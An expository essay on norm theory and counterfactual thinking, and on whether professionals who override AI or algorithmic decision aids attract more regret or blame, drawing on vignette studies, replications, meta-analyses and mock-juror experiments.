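# Norm theory and the judgment of professionals who depart from algorithmic recommendations

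## Norm theory and the idea that a recommendation sets the expected course

Norm theory is a psychological account of how people come to see an event as normal or surprising. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986) proposed in *Norm Theory* that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind. When a better alternative comes to mind easily, a bad outcome seems less inevitable and hurts more. The theory concerns events in general, from missed flights to robberies, but it also bears on the decisions of professionals, such as doctors and judges, who increasingly work with decision aids. A decision aid is any tool, from a scoring rule to an AI system, that gives a professional a recommendation or finding on a case. If the tool's advice sets the normal course, a professional who decides against it and meets a bad outcome should feel more regret, or attract more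 blame, than one who followed it and met the same outcome.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave 282 mock jurors (research participants who judge a hypothetical lawsuit) a case about a missed brain bleed. A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and has a brain CT to check for bleeding. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees the flag, reads the scan and reports no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make a bleed worse, suffers irreversible brain damage, and sues. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described what happens when a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns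 out to be wrong: "this will be used against you". The team did not test why this would happen, but norm theory is one possible explanation.

Following a decision aid means deciding as it recommends, and overriding it means deciding against it, as this radiologist did with the flag. Afterwards the patient's family may well think "if only the radiologist had gone with the AI". This is a counterfactual thought, one about how things could have gone otherwise. Some features of the day are easier to change in imagination than others, and psychologists call this ease mutability. Kahneman and Miller use "norm" to mean the set of alternatives that an event brings to mind. In everyday use, the word can also mean what people usually do (a descriptive norm) or what they ought to do (a prescriptive norm). Much of the trouble with applying the theory to decision aids comes from confusing these senses.

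### How an event gets its norm

Kahneman and Miller begin with a probe, which may be an event that someone experiences or the mention of a category such as "dog". The probe activates a few representations at once, perhaps half a dozen or fewer, some strongly and others faintly. People retrieve some of these from memory and construct others on the spot. In the paper's example of construction, Marty loves his aunt and tends to show his emotions. If he stays dry-eyed at her funeral, someone who knows him may be surprised, even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else at the funeral is crying. The observer imagines a weeping Marty, rather than remembering one, and the real Marty seems odd by comparison.

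Each representation has values on various attributes: a dog has a size, a scan report has a verdict. The values are a little blurred, so each representation spreads over a range of them. Add up the spreads, giving more weight to whatever comes to mind more strongly, and the total at each point is the availability of that value. Kahneman and Miller then rescale, so that the most available value has a normality of 1 and every other value has a fraction of that. In symbols, with wᵢ for the strength of representation i and pᵢ(x) for its spread at value x:

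A(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

N(x) = A(x) / A(m), where m is the most available value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a juror thinks about what radiologists do with a flagged scan, "reports a bleed" has an availability of 8 and "clears the scan" has 2. Clearing the scan then has a normality of 2/8, or 0.25. If the juror then remembers an uncle whose doctor rightly ignored a false alarm, and the availability of clearing rises to 4, its normality doubles to 0.5 while the normality of reporting stays at 1. If these were probabilities, they would have to sum to one, so raising the value for clearing would lower the value for reporting. An override can therefore be rare without seeming very abnormal if a few vivid cases of justified overriding come to mind.

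For decision aids, the most important claim in Kahneman and Miller's theory is that people compute norms after the event. They describe an onlooker in a restaurant who sees the first guest to taste the soup wince as if in pain. If the same guest later jumps at a waiter's touch, the onlooker doesn't find it strange. The onlooker had not predicted the jump, but it reminds the onlooker of the wince, and the two events make sense together.

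Any specific expectation that someone held beforehand still becomes part of the norm, so the AI flag could affect how a juror judges an override in two ways. A juror who reads the story in order might expect, on reaching the flag, that the radiologist will report a bleed. Or the juror might expect nothing in particular, learn of the brain damage, and only then think back to the flag. Thinking back distinguishes norm theory from an ordinary theory of violated expectations. It also means that asking people beforehand what they expect a radiologist to do would not fully measure the norm they apply later. Thinking back is closely related to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. Kahneman and Miller note that retrieving episodes that fit the outcome favours hindsight.

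Kahneman and Miller add that people cannot disregard the thoughts that have come to mind but should not count. In their example, a speaker reads out that an athlete weighs 102 kg, converts this to 280 pounds, and at once corrects it to about 220. They expect the wrong figure to keep making the athlete seem heavier to listeners, even though the listeners know the right one. By the same reasoning, a juror who accepts that an AI tool is often wrong would still have its flag in mind as one alternative to what the radiologist did.

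### What people change when they undo an event

Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1981) had already begun to explain, in *The Simulation Heuristic*, which alternatives come to mind. They proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a mental model, and judge how readily the world could have produced an outcome by how easily the model reaches it. In the study that norm theory relies on most, students at the University of British Columbia had to imagine how a fatal road accident could have been avoided.

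Two groups of students read about Mr Jones, a banking executive killed on his drive home. He stopped at a junction when the light turned amber, and when he set off again, a teenage boy on drugs drove a light truck into his car at top speed. One group read that Mr Jones had left work at his regular time but driven along the shore to enjoy the view instead of taking his usual route. The other group read that he had taken his usual route but left early to do some chores. Both versions mentioned the possibilities of taking the shore road and leaving early, and differed only in which one was the exception that day. The students then continued the sentence "If only…" as the family might have. Their first answers were as follows.

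| What the answer changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time of leaving | 2 | 16 |
| Mr Jones stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

When people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they mostly change something exceptional back to normal. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to skiing downhill in cross-country skiing, and replacing something routine with an exception to the harder work of climbing. People do not undo an accident by removing its least probable element. None of the students suggested that Mr Jones could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though this would have saved him just as surely.

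Kahneman and Miller later summarised the result by saying that over 80% of the answers mentioning route or time restored the normal value. That figure is correct (49 of 59), but it makes the effect look stronger than it was. The normal value was restored in 33 of 35 such answers when the route was unusual, but in only 16 of 24 when the time was. More than half of all the answers, 68 of 127, mentioned neither route nor time.

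The answers about the amber light are harder to explain. In the story, Mr Jones's family knew that he habitually braked hard at lights, so driving through would have been the exception for him, yet 33 students imagined him surviving that way. This is probably because witnesses in the story remark that he could easily have gone through. If so, mentioning another option can make it easy to imagine, whether or not it was the usual thing to do. An AI flag also mentions another option, so it could make an override more mutable without making that option the expected course.

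Besides the contrast between exception and routine, Kahneman and Miller proposed that people imagine an improvement more readily than a deterioration. In unpublished work by Daniel Read, participants had to reverse the result of a simple card game by changing one card. They usually strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one, even though very strong hands are more exceptional. In a tennis example, 92 people read about two players knocked out on a tie-break, one by his own unforced error and the other by an opponent's ace. Of these readers, 85% thought the player who had made the error would spend more time thinking about the match that night.

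Attention also affects which parts of an event people imagine differently. Kahneman and Tversky wrote another version of the story, with more about the drugged boy and his quarrel with his father. Some students completed the "if only" sentence for Mr Jones's relatives, and others completed it for the boy's. Only 28% of those answering for the Jones family mentioned the boy, although he was the obvious cause of the crash, while 68% of those answering for the boy's family removed him from the scene. Kahneman and Miller interpret this to mean that people imagine changes to whoever is in focus and take the background as given. They also report suggestive evidence that order matters. When asked to change one letter in the pair XF, most people change the F, as if the first letter were already settled.

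Nearly all of this suggests that people will imagine the radiologist acting differently. The lawsuit focuses on the radiologist and leaves the emergency team in the background. A correct reading would have been an improvement. The reading also came after the flag, so people take the flag as given and imagine a different reading. But focus and improvement would draw attention to the radiologist even if the hospital had no AI, because it is easy to think "If only the radiologist had seen it" after any missed bleed. A theory of decision aids has to explain how much the flag adds to that thought.

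### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to decision aids, norm theory yields an argument with four premises.

1. The recommendation marks one option as the expected course.
2. An override is therefore an exception.
3. When an override ends badly, people find it easy to imagine that the professional had followed the advice and that things had gone better.
4. The easier this is to imagine, the more regret the professional feels and the more blame others assign.

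It follows that the same bad outcome should bring more regret or blame when a professional has overridden a recommendation than when they have followed it. This prediction applies the exceptionality effect, in which people regret a bad outcome more after unusual behaviour than after routine behaviour. Extending the effect from habits to advice is the new step, and it depends on the first two premises.

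The first premise is less obvious than it looks, because some tools give only a finding or a score. A CT flag describes a patient's brain and contains no instruction to the radiologist, so the observer has to infer from "this scan is abnormal" that the normal thing now is to report a bleed. A bail tool that recommends detention or release requires no such inference. When the inference is required, two observers could agree on what the tool found and disagree about what a professional would normally do next.

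The second premise depends on what the override is an exception to. Kahneman and Miller borrow an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A man with a stomach ulcer has indigestion, which his wife puts down to the parsnips he ate and his doctor puts down to the ulcer. They do not really disagree, because she is comparing today with his other days and the doctor is comparing him with other patients. In the same way, a radiologist who clears a third of all flagged scans would compare the fatal reading with many other overrides that ended well, and might find nothing exceptional in it. A juror has no such memories, but Kahneman and Miller argue that a single instance is enough to set up a norm for an unfamiliar category. A juror who has never thought about AI in radiology could therefore build a norm from the one flag in the story. If they are right, outsiders should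 find an override stranger than insiders do, and professionals' own regret may not predict well how much a jury will blame them.

The third premise requires both that following the advice comes to mind and that it would have led to a better outcome. In the brain-bleed case it would have, because the patient would not have received t-PA if the report had noted the bleed. In many other decisions this is less clear, since a patient who died after a physician rejected a recommended drug might have died on the drug too. The argument is strongest when the outcome shows that the advice was right, and weaker when nobody can tell.

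Kahneman and Miller's emotional amplification hypothesis holds that people respond more strongly to an event when its causes are abnormal. They support it with short vignettes, mostly about what one character would feel, but blame does not always follow regret. In one vignette, most respondents expected a man who had broken his own habit to feel more regret than a man who had kept to his, but they expected the second man to be criticized more. Kahneman and Miller's account of causes may connect better to blame. In their view, a cause has to be something that could easily have been otherwise, so a default value cannot be one. People don't explain an ordinary house fire by the presence of oxygen, for example. If following the AI is the default, then a radiologist's decision to override it explains why the patient came to harm, while a decision to follow it does not. Causing harm is not the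 same as being at fault for it, but people tend to start from the cause when they look for fault.

### Forecast, habit or rule

The claim that a recommendation "becomes the norm" can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The "expected course" may mean a forecast, as when an observer who knows the algorithm flagged a bleed expects this radiologist to report one. In Kahneman and Miller's model, such expectations enter the norm directly, and they can form on the spot from a single story.

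The expected course may be a descriptive norm, meaning that radiologists usually go along with flags of this sort. The flag alone doesn't show whether they do. In a department where the tool raises many false alarms, radiologists routinely clear flagged scans, and one who accepted every flag would be unusual. The argument should then reverse, and following the flag should be the decision that is easier to mentally undo.

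The norm may also be prescriptive, a rule that professionals should follow the tool or have a good reason when they do not. A hospital policy or a court could impose such a rule. Kahneman and Miller's theory partly covers this case, since they include what should have happened among the alternatives to an event and think ideal values come to mind easily even when they are uncommon. But people can be blamed simply for breaking a rule. Where a prescriptive norm is in force, extra blame for an override can therefore be explained without counterfactual thought, which makes the effect norm theory describes hard to distinguish from plain disapproval.

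Experimenters can set some of these norms by describing what is conventional. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) varied whether the conventional decision-maker was a human or an algorithm. Participants read that either an admissions officer or an algorithm had assessed a college's applications for ten years, and that about 85% of colleges did the same. They then read that either the officer or the algorithm had taken a test and failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a six-point scale. When officers were the convention, the algorithm's mistakes scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When algorithms were the convention, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60.

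The gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. When asked whether to keep the decision-maker that had just failed, participants reversed their preference to favour whichever was conventional. The description said that colleges depended on the method as well as that its use was long-standing and widespread, so the change is hard to attribute to a descriptive norm alone. The experiment is about who does the job and doesn't involve a professional overriding a recommendation, so it bears on the argument only indirectly. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a machine's advice is automatically the expected course. For someone who thinks of scan reading as a doctor's work, the exceptional feature of the brain-bleed case may be that an AI was involved at all.

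### Four outcomes and a baseline

A professional can follow or override the recommendation, and the outcome can be good or bad. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bleed, that gives four combinations.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | The AI flags a bleed, the radiologist reports it, and the patient does not get t-PA | The AI clears the scan, the radiologist agrees, and both have missed a bleed |
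| Override | The AI flags a bleed, the radiologist clears the scan, and there was none | The AI flags a bleed, the radiologist clears the scan, and there was one |

Most of the debate compares the two cells on the right, which differ in more than whether the professional followed the recommendation. In a case like this, a radiologist whose override ends badly had a correct warning from the tool, while one who followed the tool to a bad outcome had a wrong recommendation and no warning. That difference alone would make some extra blame for the override reasonable, whatever anyone imagined. The confound is built into yes-or-no cases, so careful wording in a vignette can't remove it.

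The two cells on the left deserve more attention than they tend to get, because emotional amplification should apply to good outcomes too. A radiologist who clears a flagged scan and turns out to be right has produced a good outcome through an exceptional act, and should feel more pleased, and perhaps earn more credit, than one who agreed with a correct tool. Someone who only thinks that doctors ought to obey the software would not give this extra credit.

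Even a clean difference between the two bad cells leaves a question open. Suppose jurors blame the radiologist more for an override than for following. Overriding might have made things worse for the radiologist, or following might have given some cover, or both. To tell these apart, a study needs a no-aid baseline: how harshly people judge the same decision and the same outcome when no decision aid was used. Blame above the baseline after an override with a bad outcome is a penalty for overriding. Blame below it after following advice that proved wrong is protection from following. Writing B for the level of blame,

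B(override) − B(follow) = [B(override) − B(no aid)] + [B(no aid) − B(follow)],

where the first bracket is the penalty and the second is the protection. A study without the middle term can measure only their sum. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, for instance, asked 212 people about regret and disappointment after advice on airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment had gone wrong or had been rejected to the chooser's cost. Their design has no condition without advice, so any difference in regret between followers and rejecters could be a penalty, a protection or a mixture.

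Bernstein's group did include a no-AI condition in an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). For the missed brain bleed, 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed, 56.3% when there was no AI, and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. Compared with having no AI, the share was 16.6 points higher when the AI found the bleed and 6.3 points lower when it missed it, though the smaller difference could easily have arisen by chance.

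Norm theory might have predicted this lopsidedness. When a radiologist wrongly overrides a flag, imagining that they followed it both restores the normal course and improves the outcome. When they wrongly agree with the tool, these two aims conflict. Agreement was routine, so it is hard to imagine otherwise, but the outcome would have been better if the radiologist had spotted what the machine missed. In Read's card game, the tendency to imagine a better outcome was stronger. The penalty for a wrong override should therefore be the more robust of the two effects. However, the same pattern would appear if jurors simply thought that a correct warning matters and that a machine's mistake is no excuse, so these results do not distinguish between the explanations.

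The baseline will also change. It measures blame for a doctor who worked without AI when doing so was normal. If nearly every hospital starts running scans through such a tool, working without one will become the exception. People will start to think "if only they had used the AI", and blame in the no-aid condition should rise. The measured penalty for overriding would then shrink even if jurors blamed radiologists who override as much as before.

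### What would count against the argument

The most direct test varies how common overriding is while holding the tool's accuracy fixed. Researchers would tell one group of jurors that radiologists at this hospital clear most of the scans the AI flags, and tell another group that they rarely do, giving both the same error rate for the AI. If both groups blame the radiologist equally for the override, the descriptive norm does not affect blame, and the second premise fails for the descriptive sense of "norm". The test is hard to run because people who hear that experienced radiologists ignore a tool will tend to conclude that the tool is poor, whatever error rate they have read.

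Another possible test is to have jurors judge the override before they learn how the patient fared. Norm theory ties the extra blame to a bad outcome that people wish undone, so it predicts little extra blame at that stage. If jurors condemn the radiologist just as strongly without knowing the outcome, they are probably objecting to the breach of a rule or to a careless decision. A lack of extra credit for overrides that turn out well would also be evidence against the theory, for the reason given above.

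One could also replace the AI's warning with a nurse's note or a blood test that indicates a bleed as reliably but that nobody regards as a recommendation. If the radiologist gets as much blame for discounting that evidence as for overriding the AI, then information explains the verdicts and the status of the advice adds nothing. The earlier finding from Bernstein's group that jurors blame the radiologist less when they know the AI's error rate already gives this explanation some support. An error rate changes how sensible the override was, but it less clearly changes how easily a juror can picture the radiologist agreeing with the flag, especially if, as Kahneman and Miller hold, people cannot remove an alternative once it has come to mind.

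Finally, the "if only" thoughts must contribute to jurors' blame of the radiologist rather than just accompany it. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* reports experiments in which people who heard counterfactual statements about an event inferred that the event had been exceptional. A plaintiff's lawyer who keeps repeating "if only the radiologist had listened to the AI" could thus persuade jurors that overriding the AI is unusual, in which case the thought would produce the apparent norm of following it.

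Norm theory might be made to fit any result. Kahneman and Miller conceded that they understood how people retrieve memories far better than how they construct alternatives that never happened. Their rules also sometimes conflict, as when a professional follows bad advice, so someone who already knows the verdicts can usually find a rule that fits them. The remedy is to collect "if only" answers separately, as Kahneman and Tversky did for Mr Jones, from people who have not been asked about blame, and to use those answers to predict the verdicts.

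## Experiments on regret and blame when people depart from routine

The evidence for the exceptionality effect comes from experiments in which nobody uses a decision aid. Participants read about drivers, shoppers or investors who come to harm, and say how much regret they expect or how much compensation they would award. Few of these experiments test whether observers blame someone for breaking a routine.

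### The original vignettes

In one of Kahneman and Miller's vignettes, Mr Adams has an accident while driving home on his regular route. Mr White has a similar accident on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Of 92 respondents, 82% expected Mr White to be more upset.

In another vignette, Mr Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. Mr George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Both men then learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with company B. Of 138 respondents, 92% expected Mr George, who had acted, to feel more regret. Kahneman and Miller's explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they did not do.

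The share vignette applies only to some overrides. If a flag from the software starts treatment unless a doctor steps in, only overriding it requires an act. A radiologist who has to write a report acts whether she follows the software or overrides it, so any extra regret about overriding would have to come from its being unusual.

In the third vignette, Mr Jones almost never gives lifts to hitchhikers and Mr Smith often does. Yesterday each man picked up a hitchhiker, who robbed him. Of 138 respondents, 88% expected Mr Jones to feel more regret, but 77% thought other people would criticise Mr Smith more severely.

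### Why regret and criticism can diverge

Kahneman and Miller concluded from the hitchhiker answers that regret is not just internalised blame from other people. Their theory suggests that the answers about regret and blame differ because Mr Jones compares yesterday with his own past drives, while outsiders are more likely to compare the two men with other drivers, and by that standard Mr Smith is the unusual one. Kutscher and Feldman (2018) repeated the vignette in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* and asked which man's behaviour was more common in society. Of their participants, 95% said Mr Jones's, and 91% expected people to criticise Mr Smith more.

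A simpler explanation for the criticism is that Mr Smith keeps taking a well-known risk. People may think him reckless no matter how many other drivers do the same. The vignette cannot separate the two explanations, because his habit is both unusual and dangerous.

Suppose two radiologists each clear a scan that an algorithm flagged, and both miss a bleed. One almost never overrides the algorithm, while the other does so every week, although most of their colleagues follow it. If the pattern from the hitchhiker experiment carries over, the first radiologist will feel more regret and the second will attract more criticism. Findings about regret therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence about criticism, or vice versa.

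### Compensation and the attempt to replicate it

Miller and Cathy McFarland tested whether people also award victims more money when the misfortune is abnormal. They told participants that victim compensation boards wanted the public's view. In one story, a man is shot and severely injured during a robbery, either in the shop he uses most or in another he has gone to because his regular shop is closed for renovations. Kahneman and Miller report that participants recommended over $100,000 more for the same injury when it happened in the unusual shop, although they did not think he had been more likely to get shot there.

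In the other story, a man survives a plane crash in a remote area but dies of exposure. Participants recommended more compensation for his family when he died a quarter of a mile from safety than when he died 75 miles away. He had not broken a habit, so this result concerns how easily people can imagine a rescue. Participants' responses to both stories measure sympathy for a victim, and participants did not judge whether anyone was at fault.

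Kutscher and Feldman preregistered their replication, publishing their plans before collecting data. They recruited 684 Americans online in two rounds of 342. Participants in both rounds read the robbery story, but only those in the first read the hitchhiker and accident vignettes. Effect sizes for the robbery are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

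| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker: more regret for the man who rarely gives lifts | 88% | 92% |
| Hitchhiker: more criticism for the man who often does | 77% | 91% |
| Accident: more upset on the unusual route | 82% | 81% |
| Robbery: more compensation in the unusual shop | d = 0.36 | d = 0.09 and 0.05 |
| Robbery: more regret in the unusual shop | Not measured | d = 0.50 and 0.56 |

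Kutscher and Feldman also report d = 3.12 for regret in the hitchhiker vignette and 1.58 in the accident vignette. They converted these values from forced choices between two men, so comparing them with the robbery figures would be misleading.

The compensation effect almost disappeared. In the first round, answers clustered around $500,000, which the question described as a typical award. Kutscher and Feldman removed that description for the second round and still found no effect. They reconstructed the robbery story because the original article did not print it, so a difference in wording might explain the result. But the original estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.68.

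The compensation people award may depend more on whether a precaution failed than on whether someone broke a habit. In *Judgements of compensation for misfortune*, Ritov and Baron asked how much a third party should pay passengers hurt when a train encounters a fallen tree. In some versions an automatic device fails to stop the train, and in another it works but the sudden stop injures people. Participants awarded more when the injury came from an exception to the routine. The exception could be a machine's failure, which is closer to an AI system missing a bleed than to a doctor overriding the system.

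In the second round of the robbery replication, participants rated the victim's regret at 3.96 out of 5 if he had gone to his usual shop, 4.34 if renovations had sent him elsewhere, and 4.69 if he had gone elsewhere for a change of pace. The first round gave the same order, though the gap between the forced and the chosen exception was too small to rule out chance. An override is normally a chosen exception, so the regret it causes should be toward the higher end of this range.

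People may also blame exceptions more because they seem more freely chosen. In *Exceptionality Effect in Agency*, Fillon, Lantian and colleagues (2022) found that people attribute more free will to an exceptional choice than to a routine one, provided circumstances did not force the exception. By analogy, a radiologist who overrides a flag may seem to have acted more freely than one who goes along with it, and so may seem more responsible for the result. That would produce a penalty for overriding even if nobody in the case felt regret.

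### What the pooled evidence measures

*Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) combined 48 studies of people who broke or kept to their own past routine. In the 35 studies where participants judged one story at a time, the average effect was g = 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.79), where Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. In the 13 studies that presented the two characters side by side, as the hitchhiker vignette does, the average was 1.98. Side-by-side stories draw attention to the one thing that differs, so the smaller effect better indicates how people react to a single case.

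The experiments used several measures, and they did not all concern the same person.

| Measure | Average effect (g) | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Regret and other negative feelings | 0.66 | Mostly how the person in the story would feel |
| Counterfactual thought | 0.39 | How the outcome could have been different |
| Self-blame | 0.44 | How far the victim would feel to blame |
| Compensation | 0.39 | What the victim should receive |
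| Punishment | 0.51 | What the offender who harmed the victim should suffer |

None of these measures shows how much observers blame the person who departed from routine, though the punishment figure is easily misread that way. In one of the underlying experiments, mock jurors punished a mugger more severely when his victim had taken an unusual route home. In Macrae's (1992) *A Tale of 2 Curries*, people likewise judged those who caused an accident more negligent, and fined them more, when exceptional circumstances had preceded it. The equivalent in the brain-bleed case would be a jury that was harsher on the radiologist because the patient happened to go to an unfamiliar hospital that day. Fillon and colleagues left out measures of the victim's own negligence, which would have been more relevant to the argument about overrides.

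Their results also raise a question about whether people feel regret because they imagine alternatives. If they do, breaking a routine should affect counterfactual thoughts at least as strongly as regret. The estimated effect on counterfactual thoughts was smaller, but it came from only five experiments, and its confidence interval overlapped with the one for regret. Breaking stricter routines should also have larger effects, since it is more abnormal, but the estimated effects were slightly smaller. Only five experiments used strict routines, and the difference was not statistically significant.

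Only seven of the 48 studies had more than 100 participants, and all came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or France. One check for publication bias suggested that eight studies with weaker results might be missing, but most corrected estimates stayed between 0.55 and 0.60. It is reasonable to accept that people expect more regret after a broken routine, and that the effect is medium-sized.

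### When an employer expects a particular course

A professional who overrides a decision aid may be going against an employer's expectation rather than a personal habit. Feldman and Albarracín (2016), in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, used versions of the share vignette to test whether such expectations change regret. If people regret switching shares because doing nothing is normal, they should regret it less where acting is normal.

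In the first experiment, 76 participants read about two traders at the same firm, one who switched an investment and one who did not. Each would have been $1 million better off with the opposite decision. When participants read that the firm preferred caution and judged staff on avoiding bad investments, 88% expected the trader who switched to feel more regret. This fell to 56% when the firm preferred action and judged staff on finding good investments, and was 72% when the firm had no stated preference.

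The second experiment described the habits and values of the traders' colleagues instead of the firm's policy. The corresponding figures were 87%, 48% and 71%. It made no significant difference whether the traders had decided for themselves or tossed a coin.

In the third experiment, participants imagined making the investment themselves, and each read about only one decision. In a society that valued inaction, they rated their regret at 5.46 out of 6 after switching and 2.30 after staying put. In a society that valued action, the ratings were 4.16 after switching and 4.89 after staying put. Feldman and Albarracín describe the second and third experiments as reversals of the usual effect, but the 48% in the second is close to an even split, and the difference in regret under the action norm in the third was not statistically significant. The results support the weaker claim that a norm of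 acting can remove the extra regret about acting.

This suggests that radiologists would regret a failed override more if their hospital expects them to follow the tool, and less if it expects independent readings. The same may not be true of blame. In the second experiment, the colleagues' norms affected how bad participants expected the trader to feel, but did not significantly change how responsible they thought he was. Overall, 77% thought the trader who had switched was more responsible for the loss.

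The fourth experiment, with 329 participants, described the traders as cousins and varied what their family valued. The family would learn how the investments turned out, but never what either cousin had decided. The family's norms still changed the expected regret, so fear of punishment was probably not the cause. Feldman and Albarracín take this as evidence about descriptive norms, but participants also read that the family strongly valued action or inaction. A trader can feel that he has let his family down even if they never find out, so the experiment does not separate descriptive norms from prescriptive ones.

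In the first two experiments, 76% and 69% of participants who were given no information about norms took staying put to be the norm. This is odd, because other research finds that Americans generally value action. Feldman and Albarracín suggest that the bad outcome itself may have changed what people considered normal. If they are right, a juror who did not already believe that doctors normally follow the tool might come to believe it on learning that a patient died after an override.

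### A normality bias in legal judgments

Prentice and Koehler (2003) tested blame directly in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*. Earlier research had found an omission bias, a tendency to blame people more for harmful acts than for equally harmful failures to act. Acts are often unusual as well, so Prentice and Koehler designed two experiments to separate the effect of acting from the effect of doing something unusual.

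In the first experiment, 211 students acted as mock jurors in a malpractice case about a woman who had died of colon cancer. Her doctor had used either a conventional or an unconventional treatment, and had either switched her to it or kept her on it. In every version, three experts testified that the other treatment would have given her a normal, cancer-free life. The defence replied that nobody could be certain.

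Jurors were about as likely to find the doctor negligent if he had switched treatments (58%) as if he had not (56%). The type of treatment did matter. When the doctor had switched, 68% of jurors found him negligent if the treatment was unconventional and 48% if it was conventional. When he had not switched, the figures were 62% and 50%. The student jurors then deliberated in groups, and 65 juries gave usable verdicts. They found for the family in 76% of cases with unconventional treatment and 50% of cases with conventional treatment.

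In the second experiment, 92 mock jurors judged a case about a financial adviser whose client's $1 million portfolio had fallen to $300,000. Jurors again found the adviser negligent more often if the shares were unconventional. They rated his responsibility at 4.7 out of 7 for unconventional shares and 3.7 for conventional ones, and it did not matter whether he had chosen the shares or merely kept them.

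Prentice and Koehler call this a normality bias and suggest several causes: abnormal conduct prompts "if only" thoughts, people treat common behaviour as evidence of proper behaviour, and they dislike those who break with convention. Courts once treated following custom as a complete defence to negligence, but outside medicine they now mostly treat it only as evidence. Prentice and Koehler argue that jurors who are reluctant to question common practice could in effect restore the old rule, giving professionals a reason to avoid better but unfamiliar methods. They also expect, though they did not test it, that jurors would find an expert more persuasive on what most physicians would do than on what the expert would do.

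It is less clear that the jurors were biased. A treatment that most doctors use probably has a track record, so a doctor who rejects it has more to explain. A doctor would have needed unusual foresight to choose an unconventional treatment when only that would have saved the patient. A juror could therefore sensibly find a doctor more negligent when the conventional treatment would have saved the patient, without imagining that alternative more vividly.

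The jurors' feelings also fit poorly with emotional amplification. Prentice and Koehler asked about seven reactions, including anger, sadness and a sense of betrayal, and found no differences between the versions. Jurors assigned more blame and saw a stronger causal link to the death when the treatment was unconventional, but they apparently did not feel worse. This is compatible with norm theory's account of causes, in which abnormal conduct stands out as the explanation, but it does not support the idea that stronger emotion produces the blame.

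Prentice and Koehler's result predicts that jurors will penalize a physician for overriding the tool only if they think that following it is conventional. If they think most physicians distrust the tool, the predicted penalty is for following it.

### From strangers' feelings to professionals

In most of the regret vignettes, participants guess how a stranger would feel, which is weak evidence of how a professional does feel. The participants were mainly students and online workers who read a few lines about a single event and, unlike a radiologist, had no past cases to compare it with. This is less of a problem for studies of verdicts. Jurors are also laypeople who judge a stranger from a description, so Prentice and Koehler's participants did something similar to a juror's task, although with written materials and no real defendant.

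Some evidence comes from professionals outside medicine and law. Feldman and Albarracín cite a survey in which 25 of 32 football goalkeepers saw jumping to one side as the norm when facing a penalty. The researchers who ran it argued that, because of this norm, a goalkeeper who stays in the centre and concedes will feel more regret than one who jumps and concedes. Feldman and Albarracín consider the data only partly supportive, and nobody varied the norm to test whether regret changed with it.

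A larger difficulty is that a professional's routine can conflict with the advice. Mr Jones broke his own habit, and nobody had warned him about the hitchhiker. A radiologist who has read scans unaided for twenty years keeps to her habit when she trusts her own reading over a new tool's. Following the tool would be the exception for her, so the vignettes would predict more regret if she followed it and it was wrong than if she relied on her own reading and made a mistake.

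Advice may replace a habit as the point of comparison. In three experiments, all from a single article, Fillon and colleagues found that the exceptionality effect reversed when the routine was no longer the person's default. They illustrate this with an actress who always smokes before a performance. Her doctor advises her to stop, and she resolves to. If she then lapses and the show goes badly, she may regret the cigarette, even though smoking was her routine for years. She had accepted the advice and made it her own goal, but a radiologist whose hospital has merely installed a tool may not have accepted its recommendations in the same way.

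## Mock trials of auditors and physicians who overrode earlier decision aids

Installing a tool may not change what a hospital's radiologists expect of themselves, but a court could still judge them against the tool. Accounting researchers began testing this possibility in the early 1990s, and medical researchers followed in the 2000s. The decision aids in their experiments were far simpler than today's AI. One was a score for diagnosing appendicitis that a doctor can add up on paper.

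### Auditors and their firms' own tools

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements contain serious errors or fraud. When they approve statements that later prove wrong, people who lost money by trusting those statements may sue the auditors. In 1992 American accounting firms faced more than 3,000 pending suits seeking over $13 billion, according to their professional institute's figures, cited in Gilbertson and Herron's *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*.

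Some firms introduced decision aids, hoping that their auditors would then keep to a standard the firm could defend in court. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, warned that plaintiffs could also use such a standard against the firm. They tested this idea with 82 US judges from courts of general jurisdiction, which hear most kinds of case. The judges relied on the firm's internal guidance when they evaluated the claims of injured parties.

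A judge can do this without imagining how the audit might have gone. A firm's guidance on how its auditors should work is already a prescriptive norm, so an auditor who departs from it has broken the firm's own rule. The finding also doesn't show whom the guidance helps, because judges who rely on it might blame auditors more for ignoring it, less for following it, or both.

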